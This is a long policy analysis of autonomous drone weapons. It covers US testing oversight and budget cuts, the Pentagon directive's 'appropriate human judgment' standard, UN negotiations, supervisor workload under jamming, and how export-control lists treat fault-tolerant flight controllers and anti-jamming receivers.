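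This could help testers learn more from each successful trial by showing which faults left the weapon close to its limit. But van Beers and colleagues expect the indicator to give no warning of an immediate, catastrophic fault. It may warn of a propeller wearing down, but not of one being shot off. It also measures only stability, and a drone following false satellite signals may fly steadily in the wrong direction.

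### US test guidance and the office that checks it

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including tests against opponents who adapt. It also requires engineers to retest a weapon after changes to confirm that its safety features still work. The directive sets no minimum number of trials, no maximum failure rate and no list of fault combinations, so the quality of a test depends heavily on the people who plan and review it.

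The Pentagon's broader test policies also have gaps. A December 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that they did not consistently follow leading practices such as involving testers early. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Pentagon had acted on none of the GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

Congress may write more detailed rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's June draft, which would create a store of data on failures and near misses. The draft would also require the Pentagon's independent test office to ensure that these weapons work "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the wider defence bill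 on 8 December.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to do this with far fewer people. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had not worked, to judge weapons independently of the armed services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts on the grounds that redundant and non-essential work slowed the delivery of weapons.

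According to Warren's office, quoting GAO, authorised civilian posts at the test oversight office fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. That leaves almost six programmes per civilian post, up from about two, although the count excludes military staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, lacked the expertise for some programmes and lost access to test data for about two months.

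Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts could get weapons into service faster. Speed is valuable when an enemy adapts within months, but new weapons that arrive quickly also have the shortest track record. GAO found concern among the office's staff that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the appropriators warned in 2025 of a growing need for independent testing, especially in the cyber and electromagnetic fields, the second of which includes jamming.

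The office's budget may now be cut, as its staff was. The figures below for 2025, 2026 and the 2027 request come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) by the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. The last row comes from a June draft by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

| Fiscal year | Amount for the test office | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $348.7 million | Actual |
| 2026 | $336.1 million | Enacted |
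| 2027 | $112.4 million | Requested |
| 2027 | $127.4 million | House draft |

The request would cut the test office's budget by 67 percent from the 2026 amount, and the House draft would cut it by 62 percent. Warren's office writes that the 2025 order had already cut the budget by almost 80 percent, but the enacted 2026 budget was only about 4 percent below the previous year's. Congress had not settled the 2027 amount by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, proposes temporary funding until 19 March 2027 and contains no full-year budget for the test office.

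According to a PolicyRisk summary, a Senate bill would make the commander of a new robotics command the main operational test authority for autonomous systems. The Senate committee's draft would also give such a command responsibility for using these systems in operations. The commander would then judge weapons that the same command wanted to field, which is the conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid in 1983.

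Outsiders have also lost a way to check the results. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by the end of July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

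## What human approval and supervision do governments require?

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a weapon enters service, because test results alone can't settle that question. A government can also require a person to approve each attack, or to watch the weapon and stop it if necessary. The United States requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before the armed forces use them, but does not require a person to approve each attack. At the UN, states agree that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed on a binding rule.

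### Two reviews for an American autonomous weapon

Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded for real operations. Formal development usually begins once engineers have a preliminary design.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
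| Human judgement | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its crew's training allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone watches for new conditions that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
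| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The early review matters because some safety features are hard to add later. For example, a stop function that shares no parts with the main controller is much easier to include in a first design than to add to a finished weapon.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though they still go through ordinary procurement:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, if they have no autonomous mode.
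- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only objects as targets, not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive also doesn't cover unarmed drones. The armed forces could therefore put a fault-tolerant controller in a reconnaissance drone, then in an armed drone whose pilot marks every target, without the three officials reviewing it. Their review begins only when the weapon can choose its own targets, and by then the controller may have made that ability much easier to add.

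An upgrade to an approved weapon needs new reviews if it takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved. The officials have to consider changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected countermeasures. A controller that lets the weapon fly through heavier jamming would change the algorithms and probably the expected countermeasures, so it seems likely to need new reviews. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and a long series of small software updates might never include one large enough to require a review.

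The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable AI measures in Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026.

### What counts as "appropriate" judgement?

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase, although it defines specialised terms such as "state transition matrix". The Arms Control Association notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

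Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search an area five kilometres across for 20 minutes and attack any tank it finds. The commander has used judgement in choosing the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody looks at the individual tanks before the weapon fires. That judgement may be enough in an empty desert but far too little in a town where families are driving out past the tanks. The directive gives no test to tell these cases apart.

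There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open, because one fixed rule would not suit both a weapon that intercepts missiles, which may have a few seconds to act, and an attack on a bridge, which can wait for hours. Courts often apply standards this vague, and their published decisions gradually clarify what the standards mean. The Pentagon's standard has not been clarified in this way. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapons.

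Official descriptions of the policy can be misleading. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase normally means that a person must act before each attack. But the directive allows autonomous weapons, which need no such action, if they pass review or qualify for an exemption. The official's statement is accurate only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop.

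The directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's AI principles, one of which is that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. This doesn't show that any weapon skipped its senior review, but it is a reason not to assume that practice matches the written policy.

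### The revision ordered in 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The revision was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and the 2023 text was apparently still current in early December.

Critics and supporters of the memorandum disagree about where revising the directive will lead. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and considered it sensible to update the directive as the technology changes. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets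 Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. This makes the directive's wording more important, because the directive is the main rule that the chain of command has to apply.

CSIS argues that the revision should also cover the software that commands the weapons. A program might combine reports from many sensors, choose a target and send the nearest drone to strike it. An official who looked only at the drone might not classify it as autonomous because it carries out a command, even though no person chose the target. CSIS would apply the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it runs on the weapon. This would close the gap, and it fits the directive's test, which depends on who selects the target.

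### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process into law and specifying what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, its draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way for people to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
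- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also create the store of incident reports mentioned earlier and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

Much of the language comes from other bills, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Two qualifications weaken Kelly's bill considerably. All of its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a weapon with no radio receiver, which would make it harder to stop, and then argue that this design exempts it from the requirements for supervision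 and intervention.

Jamming can also make the bill's rule on manual control physically impossible to follow. The rule requires a mechanism that lets people take over when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". A pilot can still fly a drone over the radio link if jamming has blocked only the satellite signals, but if it has blocked that link too, nobody can take control and the drone has to rely on rules that people set before launch. The bill calls this mechanism "fail-safe", but returning a drone to manual control does not in itself make it harmless.

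A drone can keep records without a working link during the attack, but the records have to survive. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, leaving investigators with only the data the operator's equipment received, and jamming can interrupt that transmission. A reusable drone can return with its log, but for a single-use weapon, a serious record-keeping requirement would have to specify what data the drone sends and when.

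Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of cases in which a weapon chose the wrong target, even if no attack followed, and to model its reporting on aviation safety systems. The repository might prove useful because a supervisor who stopped a drone from attacking a bus would give engineers evidence of the fault before it killed anyone. The bill would also protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns about reliability.

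Congress's defence leaders released a negotiated bill on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes it as a product of the committee's June version and a version the House passed on 22 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the availability of the test office's annual reports and on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. The June draft is good evidence of what the committee wanted, but only the wording of the final act can bind the Pentagon.

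### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that the defense secretary announced the military's twelfth combatant command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the command's first commander and 1 October 2027 for its initial operations.

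A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee summarised its bill as "permitting the establishment" of such a command under a different name. But according to the memo Vincent obtained, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation, so the Pentagon may still go ahead with part of the plan.

The command's approved mission emphasises speed, scale and low cost. A Senate staff member quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) said the bill would give the command limited powers to buy equipment and some authority over testing. Because one commander would help buy, test and use the weapons, the three officials who conduct the senior reviews would be an important outside check.

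The 2023 directive doesn't fully cover this arrangement. It applies to every combatant command, and forbids them to use or modify a weapon in ways that require senior approval unless they have that approval. But only the heads of the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command must submit new weapons for review. A new command with "service-like authorities" would not be on that list. The revised directive could easily add it, and should do so before the command starts buying its own weapons.

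### Human judgement and control in the UN draft

The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 uses a phrase almost as open-ended as the American one. According to GGE on LAWS, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons within international law. Like the US directive, the draft then lists measures meant to achieve this. Some concern deactivation and changes to the mission. Others would have states keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, have a person assess the legal obligations, and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

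The wording is a compromise. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain that some states wanted "meaningful human control", which implies constant decision-making by a person, while others thought the necessary human involvement depended on the circumstances. The chair's phrase combined control with judgement and made the amount required depend on the context. Most states accepted it in 2025, though India and Israel had reservations.

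Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law of war already requires human judgement and control by implication. The United States considered the principle of human judgement and control useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement in itself. A state that uses a weapon without such control is therefore already breaking the law on the Austrian view, but on the American view it does so only if the attack violates some other rule, for example by failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

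### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An earlier version of the draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December version did not include that language. Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored, arguing that people can't exercise meaningful control without those qualities.

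*Predictable* effects mean a commander knows before launch what will happen if a fault-tolerant weapon's camera fails. A *reliable* weapon responds properly each time. *Traceable* means investigators can reconstruct how an attack came about, and *explainable* means someone can give the reasons in terms a person understands.

A weapon can meet one government requirement and fail another. For example, a complete log of the 20 numbers that guided Dash and colleagues' simulated drone would help to trace a mistake, but it wouldn't show a person why the drone made it.

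After the deletion, the December draft still expected the people responsible to be able to "adequately" anticipate and control a weapon's effects, which covers much of what predictability means. It had no equally direct replacement for traceability or explainability, which matter most after something has gone wrong, so Human Rights Watch's objection is strongest on those two.

The expert group returned to the issue at its session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows delegates discussing a revised text that again included the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Mexico welcomed these words. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, supported requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable, and argued that any responsible user would want both.

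Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Nobody can perfectly predict how learned controllers will behave, so an unqualified rule might exclude nearly all of them. With a qualifier, each state would decide how much unpredictability to accept.

Britain's delegate also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable" and suggested dropping "traceable" as a separate term. She argued that engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's data and decision logic can be reconstructed, which is closely related to explainability. Britain wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. It also wanted training throughout the chain of command, especially for operators.

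This standard is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector could ask a commander to explain what the weapon will do. But Britain also wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", which is looser than the realistic simulations Ukraine and Mexico wanted. The US directive also calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The larger dispute is over whether such standards should bind states.

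### The outcome in November 2026

Governments took up that dispute at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal. According to Jurist, the parties gave the expert group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished.

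| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing law already governs these weapons; procedural objections |
| Majority of participating governments | Existing law was not written for automated targeting decisions |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Binding rules that preserve meaningful human control |

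Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The negotiating group now has a mandate to produce an instrument, whereas its previous task was only to formulate possible elements of one. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding text in 2028.

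States that want a treaty could take the issue to another forum. Bruun and colleagues mention the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, and negotiations outside the UN, like those that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could have stronger rules, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

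### What can a supervisor achieve under jamming?

These rules don't help when a supervisor's messages can't reach the weapon. Human control then depends on decisions made before the communications link failed, so a government that uses supervision to justify a weapon should show how often the link works in combat.

Even with a clear link, a supervisor has to notice the problem. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people several tasks at once, including checking an automated monitor for failures. People caught fewer failures when the monitor's reliability was constant than when it varied.

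These were laboratory tasks without weapons or enemies, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but their direction is still a problem for fault-tolerant weapons. The better the controller handles ordinary faults, the less often the supervisor has to act, and the less prepared that person may be for the rare case when the weapon is about to attack the wrong target. The UN draft recognises a related danger, *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but it only asks states to reduce it "as much as possible".

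### One person and many drones

A typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. Armed forces want software that lets one person oversee many machines.

A simple calculation shows where this stops working. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes on average, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. With *N* drones, the share of the supervisor's time taken up is

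*ρ* = *N* × 30/600 = *N*/20.

If the requests arrive at random, the average wait before the supervisor can start on a new one is

*W* = 30 × *ρ* / [2(1 − *ρ*)] seconds.

| Drones | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait | Distance a vehicle at 50 km/h travels meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 s | 50 m |
| 10 | 50% | 15 s | 210 m |
| 16 | 80% | 1 min | 830 m |
| 18 | 90% | 2 min 15 s | 1.9 km |
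| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | – |

Adding two drones to a group of 16 more than doubles the wait, even though the supervisor still has some free time. The numbers are invented, but waits will rise just as steeply for any supervisor who checks targets one at a time and is close to full capacity.

A weapon can be formally under human supervision whether it needs approval before it attacks or attacks unless a supervisor objects. The difference matters when the supervisor has too many targets to check. If the weapon needs approval, it waits, so the armed force loses opportunities and civilians are no worse off. If it attacks unless the supervisor objects, it attacks the unchecked targets too. With 40 drones, 40 possible targets would appear every ten minutes and the supervisor could examine 20, so the drones would attack the other 20 unchecked.

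Real requests would also not arrive independently. A jammer or fog can affect a whole group of drones at once, so all of them may need attention in the same minute. The supervisor would then be busiest when the sensor data was least reliable. An armed force could reduce the risk by requiring approval for each attack and limiting each group to the number of drones one person can supervise in the busiest minute, rather than an average one, though each person would then supervise fewer drones than the software allows.

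## Can export controls keep these controllers from military users?

A government's rules on human approval bind only its own forces, but it can restrict exports to influence what other armed forces can field. The main export lists already include fault-tolerant flight control. However, they exempt anything published, including ArduPilot, PX4 and most academic research. Export controls can therefore keep proprietary code and expert help from some military users, but the basic methods remain available to everyone.

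### Lists, licences and catch-all rules

An exporter generally needs a licence to send a listed item abroad, and officials can refuse one because of the buyer, the destination or the likely use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* describes a US list of goods, software and technology. *Technology* means the information needed to develop, make or use something, so emailing source code to a foreign customer can be an export.

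Most entries on export control lists come from agreements among governments. About 40 states keep a common list of sensitive goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States revises its own list to match, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011). The separate Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and long-range drones. Its members make a voluntary pledge and carry it out through national law, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018). The European Union (2021) combines these commitments in one regulation, whose aims include security and respect for human rights and the law of war.

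Countries can also add their own items. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one EU state may require licences for items on another's national list.

*Catch-all* rules cover unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer intends a forbidden use. In the EU these uses include weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. Some authorities, including those of Flanders and Wallonia in Belgium, require a licence even if the exporter only has "grounds for suspecting" such a use, according to a European Commission notice (2026).

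Even a strict catch-all rule leaves many military buyers unrestricted. An army under no embargo can usually buy an unlisted drone controller without a licence, and governments often approve exports of listed items to allies. Export controls are designed to let governments decide which militaries can buy a technology, not generally to keep it in civilian use.

### Which algorithms do the lists cover?

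US export control entry 7D004.d (7 for navigation and avionics, D for software) covers certain source code for "fault-tolerant or self-reconfiguring" active flight control systems. The same entry appears in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) and the British version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). A new EU list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, by the trade-software company AEB, summarizes the changes and mentions none to flight control, satellite receivers or drones.

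The EU defines an *active flight control system* as one that processes data from several sensors and automatically issues commands to prevent unwanted motion. Source code for a fault-tolerant one needs a licence only if it contains technology from a companion entry, 7E004. The most relevant item in that entry covers real-time algorithms that "identify component failures and reconfigure force and moment controls", which describes active fault-tolerant control well.

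The item excludes algorithms that remove the effects of a fault by comparing redundant data sources, and responses that engineers planned in advance for anticipated failures. The table shows how this wording applies to unpublished versions of several methods.

| Method | Covered by this item? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the middle of three sensor readings | No | It compares redundant data |
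| Changing to another filter when a compass goes wrong | No | It compares redundant data |
| Loading settings prepared for a stuck rudder | No | Engineers planned the response in advance |
| Relying on a fixed safety margin | Probably not | It doesn't identify the failure |
| Detecting a lost rotor and replanning with the others | Probably yes | It identifies the failure and redistributes control in flight |
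| Running a neural network trained on simulated faults | Unclear | Training happens in advance, but the response happens in flight |

The last row shows a gap in the wording. An exporter could argue that a trained network is a pre-planned response, because its designers chose the faults and fixed its values before take-off. A licensing officer could answer that the network infers the failure from live data and adjusts the motor commands, which is what the item describes. The officer has the better argument for a controller like Kim and colleagues', which adapts to weakened motors during flight, but a weaker one for a network that never estimates what has failed.

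Related items cover algorithms that predict a failure and act before it happens, and the knowledge needed to specify certain high-performance flight controls. One of these items concerns electronic flight controls that correct the aircraft at least 40 times a second and compensate for structural damage, lost engine thrust or a shift in cargo. Zhou and colleagues' quadrotor showed that a small drone's onboard computer is fast enough to make corrections at that rate.

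Another item covers the knowledge needed to specify flight controls that survive any two faults in a row and lose the aircraft less than once in a billion flight hours. Reliability at this level matters most for airliners, so the list restricts a safety feature because it could also have military uses.

These flight-control items apply only to aircraft, so they wouldn't cover an algorithm developed for a boat, such as the ones MIT and Aurora tested for DARPA, even if it used the same mathematics. But technology required for a listed item stays controlled when someone applies it to an unlisted one.

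### Are small drones included?

The EU defines an aircraft by its type of wing or rotor, with no minimum weight and no requirement for a crew. On a plain reading, unpublished source code that lets a one-kilogram quadrotor recover from losing a rotor therefore needs an export licence, just as airliner code does.

Entry 9A012 applies to the drones themselves if they can fly beyond the operator's natural sight. It sets thresholds by *endurance*, the time a drone can stay in the air.

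| Maximum endurance | Further condition | Listed under 9A012? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | – | No |
| 30 minutes to just under 1 hour | Can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h or more | Yes |
| 30 minutes to just under 1 hour | Cannot do so | No |
| 1 hour or more | – | Yes |

A better controller can move a drone from the third row to the second, since resistance to gusts is one of the criteria, but it makes no difference for drones with less than 30 minutes' endurance. At 20 metres per second, a drone with 29 minutes' endurance can travel almost 35 kilometres one way, farther than many of the short-range strikes in Ukraine. Military export rules would cover an armed drone whatever its endurance, but not an ordinary camera drone.

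Entry 7D004 covers only *source code*, the version that programmers can read and modify. A customer who buys a finished drone normally receives compiled code, which runs but is hard to change. A separate entry covers software specially designed to operate a listed drone, whether compiled or not. Neither entry applies to the compiled controller of a drone below the thresholds. A military buyer can therefore get the fault tolerance without the source code, but can't easily adapt the controller to another airframe.

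### Receivers that resist jamming

A satellite receiver can resist jamming by using several antennas. A signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment, so software can combine the outputs to cancel whatever arrives from the jammer's direction, creating a blind spot called a *null*. Antennas of this kind appear to have made Russian guided bombs more accurate.

The EU list covers satellite receivers with "adaptive antenna systems", which create nulls of this kind and move them as conditions change. It sets no minimum number of antennas or level of resistance. It exempts receivers that only filter, switch or combine signals from several antennas and do not adapt.

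A second entry covers other receivers for aircraft, on any of three grounds:

- They work at speeds above 600 metres per second, about 30 times as fast as a typical small drone.
- They can decrypt signals reserved for military or government use.
- They have features specially designed to resist jamming or other countermeasures.

Receivers designed for civilian satellite services are exempt from the controls based on decryption and protection against jamming. The same entry also covers any receiver designed or modified for a drone listed under 9A012, even if it has no protection against jamming.

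A drone that loses its satellite signal altogether has to rely on motion sensors, and the lists set a precise threshold for those. They cover a combined unit, with motion sensors and a satellite receiver for example, that can still give a position to within 10 metres up to four minutes after losing every outside fix. Accuracy here means that half of the results fall within that distance. If a constant acceleration error *b* were the only problem, the limit would be roughly

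½ × *b* × 240² = 10, so *b* ≈ 0.00035 metres per second squared.

That is nearly 30 times smaller than the error in the earlier coasting example, which would put the drone's position off by 288 metres after four minutes. Cheap drones therefore fall well outside this entry.

The controls treat software more strictly. Entry 7D002 covers source code for operating any inertial navigation equipment, however inaccurate, or any system that gives only attitude and heading. Nearly every drone autopilot contains such code. A company's private Kalman filter could need a licence even though the flight-control entry excludes its method of rejecting a bad compass.

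### Battle damage and swarms on the US munitions list

The United States keeps a separate list for military items, with stricter rules. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes flight controls that adapt to damage or failure, if they are specially designed for military aircraft on the list and consist of more than duplicate circuits. It also includes flight controls specially designed to work after being hit by a 7.62-millimetre bullet or anything larger.

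The phrase "specially designed" limits what the munitions list covers. A controller that a company already sells for unlisted civilian drones would often fall outside it, even if an armed force then bought one. The list therefore works best for technology that began as military, but much of the technology now being adapted for weapons comes from civilian products.

The swarming entry is broader. It applies to flight-control systems for drones that work together without human input, avoid collisions, fly in formation and can adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". For armed drones, coordinating targets also counts. The entry doesn't specify a minimum number of drones, a weight or a speed. A range of 300 kilometres adds missile-related restrictions but isn't needed for the entry to apply.

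The wording also doesn't require a military aircraft. A drone light show would probably not be covered if every drone followed a preset route. Li and colleagues' tracking system is harder to classify because its drones coordinate, avoid danger zones and replan when one loses contact. If "operational environment" includes ordinary changes such as another drone's failure, many civilian rescue systems would qualify. The EU's drone entry has no swarming criterion.

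Another US entry covers flight controls that automatically change course to reduce the risk from "hostile threats". This entry separates military from civilian use by purpose, though the route-planning mathematics may be the same as for avoiding a storm.

### What published information and research are exempt from

The EU's controls on technology and software don't apply to material "in the public domain", which means material that people can pass on without restriction. Copyright doesn't remove this status, so open-source software qualifies. Code could lose the exemption if its licence limited who may receive it.

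Proprietary software can also be exempt, but only if it is sold at retail without restriction and designed for customers to install "without further substantial support by the supplier". A boxed autopilot program could qualify, but one that the supplier's engineers must tune for each customer would not.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) contain similar exemptions for published information and fundamental research. The EU's research exemption covers only *basic scientific research*, which must not be directed mainly at a practical aim. Keeping a quadrotor in the air after a rotor fails is a practical aim, so a European laboratory could need a licence to send unpublished code to a partner outside the EU. The US research exemption includes engineering, provided that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on doing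 so.

Researchers who accept restrictions on their work can go to prison for breaking them. In 2009 a US court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years. He had worked on flight-control devices for military drones under an Air Force contract, and had given graduate students from China and Iran access to restricted data. Giving such access counts as an export even if nothing is shipped abroad. The case shows that governments can enforce these rules at a university, although the contract made Roth's duties much clearer than those of most academic researchers.

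### Three hypothetical exports

Suppose three groups have each built a controller that detects a failed rotor and redistributes the work.

| Item | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper with equations and public code | Exempt in the EU and the United States | Sending unpublished improvements to a foreign partner |
| An open-source autopilot that anyone can download | Exempt in the EU and the United States | Writing a private version for a customer abroad |
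| Proprietary source code sold abroad with engineering help | Needs a licence unless an exception applies | Military rules, if the customer is building an armed drone |

The paper and the autopilot remain exempt from export controls even if an armed force uses them. Ukraine used ArduPilot against Russian air bases and needed no permission from the programmers' governments to use the public code.

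For the proprietary code, engineering help may matter more than the files. This help rules out the retail exemption and can transfer technology that the code doesn't contain. If American engineers help a foreign customer fit the controller to an armed drone, their work can count as a *defence service* under the munitions rules. It can count even if the software they install is public, because the rules cover assistance with the weapon as well as secret information.

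### Do the controls work?

Most public evidence is about hardware. In 2022 RUSI researchers examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made part, many of them ordinary commercial electronics. Civilian parts therefore reach weapons in quantity, but export controls may still have had some effect. Russia could have bought some of the parts years before restrictions tightened, and the count excludes any parts that the controls blocked.

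China has more influence over the supply of small drones than any Western government, since it makes most of them and many of their components. From September 2023 it required licences for certain drone engines, sensors and radio equipment. Ukraine nevertheless produced nearly 2 million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts. This is strong evidence that component controls cannot stop production, but without data on prices and delivery times it is hard to tell how much they slow it.

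Leaks of controller software are even harder to measure. Investigators can sometimes trace a chip recovered from a crash site through dealers, using the maker's name and batch number on it. They have no similar way to trace copied source code, especially after it has been compiled and the drone has been destroyed in an explosion.

For basic functions, there is a strong argument that commercial availability defeats the controls. Banning a technology for military use may be impractical when equal or better versions are on commercial sale, according to a Chatham House (2018) chapter on autonomous weapons. The chapter predates the war in Ukraine and concerned a military ban, but its point applies more strongly to export lists, which exempt public software by design. A government also can't recall code that people have already copied, such as the US Air Force's early self-repair program.

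Limited membership weakens the controls further. China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the missile regime, so a buyer refused elsewhere may find a supplier there. Wassenaar also decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the EU's 2025 update included controls that the international groups couldn't agree on unanimously. Adopting controls without full agreement keeps the lists current, but those controls cover fewer suppliers.

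The case for controls is that downloaded software still has to be adapted. As Ukrainian suppliers and Skydio found, fitting software to a particular drone and making it work under jamming takes time and skilled engineers. An embargoed army or a terrorist group can download the same autopilot, but it can't legally buy this help from a company in a country that enforces the rules. It has to find its own engineers, smuggle better receivers or accept a less reliable weapon.

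The delay from export controls is more useful against a small group than against a large state. Russia has its own aerospace industry and can assign a team to the problem, while a group with two or three programmers may never solve it. Controls are least effective against attackers who need only the simple functions ArduPilot already supplies, since they can get these without secret code or a visiting engineer.

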